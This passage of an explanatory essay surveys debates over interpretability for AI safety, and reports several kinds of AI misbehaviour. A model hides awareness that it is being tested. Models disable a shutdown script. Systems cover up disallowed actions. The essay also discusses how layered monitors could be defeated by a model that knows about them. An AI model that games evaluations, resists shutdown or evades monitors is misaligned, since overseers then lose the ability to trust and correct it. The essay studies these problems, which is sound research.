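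### Two cases: a model that recognised tests and a model that resisted shutdown

The team's leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic's usual alignment tests measured a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference, called a steering vector, while the model ran, the measured rate rose to about 8%. The vector required only that one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

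This was useful because the original result of 0% was plainly misleading. It is less clear what the 8% measures. The vector might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as to testing, in which case subtracting it could cause the misbehaviour it seems to reveal. Google DeepMind acknowledges this possibility but doesn't think it happened here. Lindsey reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests look for. Researchers who picked the vector that produced the most misbehaviour would therefore bias the result.

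The second case needed no access to the model's internals. Nanda's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down if it asked for the next one. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and found that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When the prompt said that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied.

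Changing a prompt is a cleaner experiment than adding a vector, because the changed prompt is still an ordinary input. In this case, changing the prompt showed that the resistance depended on the conflict between instructions. Other models may resist for different reasons, since Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally disabled the script even with the clearer prompt.

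Google DeepMind's companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, presents this kind of investigation as a central use of interpretability. If a model puts a security flaw into important code, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused. Researchers can gather evidence about one incident without proving that the whole model is safe. This suits interpretability, which the post describes as good at qualitative insights but weak at complete or precise explanations.

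### Replies from researchers who want more exploration

Lindsey agrees with much of this but worries about choosing the task too early. According to "Pragmatic Vision", his team prefers to start with an interesting question, try many things, and use an objective task as a final check. In one project, the researchers began by asking what a language model's "Assistant" character is. They spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They asked only afterward whether holding that direction at a high value would make the model harder to jailbreak.

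The Sonnet work also began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. So the strongest example in favour of proxy tasks came from researchers who didn't start with one. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover. That is a fair reason for most researchers to set stricter limits, but it makes the two-week rule advice for people with fewer advantages rather than a general account of how discoveries happen.

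Four days after the "Pragmatic Vision", Leo Gao, who works on reverse-engineering, responded with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal that Nanda's team had dropped. Nanda's team doesn't deny that the goal might be reachable with more time and investment. It calls ambitious work one bet among several and argues that the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good elsewhere. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives some support to the claim that the pragmatic approach was neglected. It estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on *Reverse engineering* and 30 to 60 on *Other interpretability*, which covers pragmatic work along with several other approaches.

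The 2026 neuron results have strengthened the case for the ambitious goal. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already legible, then part of the difficulty that discouraged Nanda's team came from the tools. The results don't remove the team's other obstacles, such as long chains of reasoning and networks that repair themselves.

Another objection is that task scores crowd out understanding. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for whether a safety metric improves. A project could score on both, but yogesh argues that in practice projects survive based on the metric, so researchers do the extra work of studying internals and then simpler methods outperform theirs.

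The example is natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One language model describes an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. As yogesh points out, nobody can tell which part of the activation produced which part of the text, and the description may include information that isn't in the activation. That is a serious weakness in an explanation. But the method has helped with safety work, so the charge that it may fail there too looks too strong. Anthropic's auditors used it to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented its situation as a test without saying so, and they checked these findings with independent methods. AI agents that used it also beat the baselines at investigating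 a deliberately misaligned model.

Nanda's team partly answers the broader worry by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives could predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. The modular addition study made predictions of this kind, and they were correct. But the study lacked a clear connection to AGI going well, and the two sides differ on this point because Nanda wants insights to be useful as well as true.

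### Anthropic's shift in 2026

On 3 December 2026, a year after the "Pragmatic Vision", Lindsey announced Anthropic's turn towards nearer-term safety work, which favours research likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's applied work focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Recent incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computer networks, have made finding these causes more urgent.

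One of Lindsey's reasons, that newer models reveal less of their reasoning, also limits the advice to try simple methods first. Nanda's team solved the Gemini case by reading the model's reasoning. But Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its steps than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, reading the reasoning will be enough in fewer cases, and researchers will more often have to look at activations.

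The team is continuing some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training to new situations. Research on generalisation has a practical use, since developers want to anticipate how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. To study how models think, the team works at several levels of abstraction instead of always starting from the smallest components. Work by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates* seems to fit this approach. They describe an improved version of the "Jacobian lens", a tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate readout to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

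## Whether interpretability can give what theorists ask for

Researchers who want theory first don't usually deny that probes and steering vectors can be useful, but they object that these tools don't provide what people would need before trusting a powerful system. They want assurance that the system isn't deceiving its overseers, a measure of how much of the system researchers have explained, and a clear account of what "deception" or "goal" means inside a network.

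### Assurance against deception

A deceptive model could pass every test and behave differently afterwards, so good behaviour is weak evidence of honesty. Examining the model's internals looks more promising, because disguising the computation that produces a text seems much harder than writing what overseers hope to read. But theorists point out that showing a model is honest this way requires ruling out every mechanism that could make it deceive.

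There are so many possible jailbreaks that developers can discover them only by trial and error. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that people who could look inside a model might be able to block all of them systematically, and also find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. According to *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025), the company aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Detecting most problems is less than the theorists want, because even a tool that caught nine in ten, though a great help, wouldn't show that a model is honest.

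Nanda once shared the hope that interpretability could make safeguards highly reliable, which he roughly defined as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In 2025 he argued that current research would not achieve this for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Interpretability tools miss features and misdescribe others, and without known correct answers to check against, nobody can tell how much they have missed. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the legible part of a network rather than in its long tail of messy rules, but he isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool can't read them.

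It is hard to prove a negative, even when a model conceals nothing. Nanda asks whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could say it contains no deceptive circuit. He is more optimistic about finding misalignment than about ruling it out, because researchers can check a suspicious finding by other means but learn little from an unsuccessful search.

In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive. This concedes most of the theorists' point, but he doesn't expect any other method to provide that guarantee either. He is mainly unsure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover, which matters more now that AI agents write and test descriptions of neurons.

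Nanda instead proposes combining several imperfect checks. A probe that uses little compute could monitor everything a model does and trigger a more compute-intensive check, such as having another model read the written reasoning, whenever it detected something suspicious. Suppose three checks each miss one deceptive act in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of the acts, or less than 1%. If they all miss the same acts, 20% still go undetected. So a check on activations can be worth adding even if it is no more accurate than a check on text, provided it fails in different cases.

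However, a model that knows about the checks might find an approach that defeats all of them. This is one reason Nanda puts more weight on earlier systems, which could be dangerous but should be easier to control. He told 80,000 Hours that if developers get those earlier stages right, they can be "pretty confident" that a system isn't sabotaging them.

A commenter on Nanda's argument suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, without having to find any deceptive circuit hidden there. This works only if "understood" means more than it usually does. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction carries exact numerical values from the original model, and those values may contain information that the feature labels don't capture. Many rules that each make sense could also combine to produce behaviour that nobody expected.

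The practical successes so far, such as the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, are mostly of the kind Nanda expects. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team also helps investigate incidents in which AI systems tried to cover up disallowed actions. In these cases there was something to find, and nobody has managed the different task of showing that a frontier model is hiding nothing.

### How much has anyone explained?

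In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI being a black box. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* recounts interpretability researchers' objections. Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. It is much harder to say how much of the problem has been resolved.

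Jacob Hilton gave his estimate of less than 0.01% for top models in response to Cammarata's essay, which Hilton thought gave the public an unrealistic picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. The estimate could be right even if Cammarata is right about most neurons, since labeling neurons doesn't explain how they work together.

Hilton's figure is best read as a rough upper limit. For a model with a trillion parameters, 0.01% would be 100 million. Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, according to *AlgZoo* (2026), ARC's paper on a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks.

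ARC is unusually exact about what an explanation should do. It must let us estimate how well the network performs by reasoning about the weights instead of trying examples. To show why examples aren't enough, Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing would probably never reveal the problem, although the mechanism would be in the weights all along.

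The smallest network that ARC discusses in detail takes two numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller one. ARC's researchers built a perfect version by hand. After it reads a and then b, one neuron holds b − a and the other holds a − b, with negative values set to zero. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The output weights turn this into a score of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the first position.

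The trained version is slightly off. The difference between its two scores is pa − qb, where p and q are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, their relative sizes guarantee a correct answer. In the other two, p and q should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network can fail only when a and b are almost equal. From this, ARC's researchers calculated an error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured. Random testing would need tens of thousands of examples to estimate the rate as precisely.

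To judge whether such an explanation is complete, ARC adds up the coincidences it relies on. A yes-or-no fact about the weights counts as one bit of surprise, like the result of a coin toss. Checking the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits. Comparing p with q in four regions adds 4 more, and the fact that they are nearly equal in the other two adds 11 bits for each region, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it, because training then accounts for all the coincidences. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly within that limit.

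The method runs into trouble very quickly:

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Network's accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

Checking regions one by one becomes hopeless as the computation gets deeper, because their number grows exponentially. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers saved work by using approximate symmetries. For the 432-parameter network, they looked for features and could interpret 5 of its 16 neurons. One of these keeps track of the largest of the numbers before the latest one. They also designed a network by hand that uses similar features and is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the researchers couldn't match them to the handmade design, so it didn't tell them how the trained network does the task.

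Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposes the more modest target of estimating without examples at least as accurately as random testing does with the same amount of computation. According to ARC, achieving even this for the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough.

An empiricist could reply that this is an odd test of understanding, since doctors know a great deal about kidneys without being able to calculate from anatomy how often kidneys fail. I think this is a good defence of useful partial knowledge, but not of the ambition to reverse-engineer a model completely. Large language models can easily do the tasks in ARC's collection, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should first be able to understand these networks.

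### Proofs, estimates and rare disasters

A proof would be stronger than an estimate, and Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues attempted proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They used small transformers that output the largest of a few numbers. The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs.

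Understanding the network makes the proof shorter. The network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, so a proof can check how strongly it favours larger numbers and how reliably it copies each one, without checking every combination of numbers. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees.

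The main obstacle to scaling up such proofs is noise. Real weights never match the explanation exactly, and a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the small discrepancies push in the same direction. These allowances add up across components until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

ARC therefore settles for less than proof. Its estimates can treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. When quantities are unrelated, small discrepancies mostly cancel out. Michael Winer of ARC illustrates the approach with the share of numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 600 do. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 60%. Winer's method starts at 50% and corrects only for the numbers actually checked, which gives about 50.00001%. The rule is never to assume that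 unseen cases resemble those already seen, an assumption that a deceptive model would exploit.

Winer hopes to apply this to powerful AI by recording a model's structure as it forms during training. Researchers would use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet on the core difficulties of alignment.

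ARC has made some progress with an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than sampling does, but that result is an average over networks with random weights. Training adds structure that random networks lack, and any deception would be part of that structure. Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify and use such structure, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

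Cryptography gives another reason for caution. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone could scramble a network's weights this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, which is why ARC wants to watch the training. This is also a problem for Olah's plan to audit systems before release, at least if the audit is meant to catch every possible form of concealment.

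### What would count as a deceptive intention?

Even with a perfect estimator, researchers would have to define what they are estimating. They can test a car detector on photographs of cars, but deception is harder to label because a false statement might be a lie, a mistake or part of a story the user asked for. To tell these apart inside a network, they would need to know what it means for the network to believe or intend something. Inspecting the network's parts separately won't settle this because, as Winer points out, deception would depend on how the parts interact.

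Facts are simpler than intentions, but even facts are hard to locate in a model, so intentions are unlikely to be easier. Researchers can record a model's activations on one prompt and insert them while it answers another, which helps them find where it stores a fact. But Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that changing a different part of the model can sometimes alter its knowledge of the same fact.

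The empiricists reply that sciences often refine their concepts by experiment. Cell biology, the model for *Zoom In*, continued to develop despite Schwann's mistake about how cells form. The finding about stored facts also supports this reply, since experiments were needed to show that "where the fact is stored" was ambiguous. Nanda's team also didn't need a definition of self-preservation to discover that Gemini resisted shutdown because its instructions conflicted.

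That works well for behaviour someone has already noticed. It helps less when researchers are searching for something nobody has seen, because they have to decide in advance what to look for. If Olah is right that models' concepts become alien once the models pass human level, definitions refined on today's models may also not fit those later ones.

The theorists haven't solved this either, and ARC couldn't have started its work if exact definitions had to come first. ARC suspects that confusion about what "explanation" means is one reason researchers have neglected small networks. Yet Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", the central word in its programme. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The plan also needs a formal account of good behaviour that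 distinguishes making the world better from making the user think it is better.

### The dispute over strategy

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, objected to the method for choosing research in Google DeepMind's "Pragmatic Vision". He thinks asking what will produce results within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

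Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thinks that reading models' reasoning, or limiting what an untrusted model can do, could make the difference between catastrophe and survival, though perhaps nobody could know beforehand that these measures would be enough. Ngo accepts that engineering might reduce the risk, but he wants to know beforehand that it will be enough, and he regards relying on it as hoping to get lucky.

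Ngo named agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as almost the only areas of AI safety that seem robustly good to him, so this isn't a dispute between theory and interpretability. He worries that pragmatic interpretability could drift from fixing models towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

Neither side's appeal to history is strong. Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity led to discoveries, and citing them leaves out the curious people who discovered nothing. Shah's claim about incremental progress depends, as he acknowledged, on a broad definition of "engineering" that includes much of what most people call science. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also helped create powerful AI. Ngo answered that the field had made its recent advances by pausing its attempt to understand intelligence.

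Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks mechanistic interpretability was a mistake from the start. He commented on the same post that he had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, and that the disappointing outcome was foreseeable. He partly blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers article he linked to, argues that researchers want a description of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph description would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model.

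Chris Potts of Stanford defends the field's record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used an interpretability method to find a better image classifier, and later discoveries about the internals of transformers led to improved designs. These examples show that looking inside networks can be productive, but most of them made AI more capable, so they don't answer Hendrycks's doubts about safety.

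The argument about length has a better answer. Olah expected the explanation of a network to be like an enormous program, which programmers can understand one piece at a time. Nanda needs only enough understanding to answer a particular question, and ARC wants algorithms to produce and use its explanations, so a person may never have to read them. Olah's answer fails if a network can't be divided into pieces that people can understand separately. So far, most of ARC's 432-parameter network hasn't been divided this way, even though it is small enough to print on a single page.
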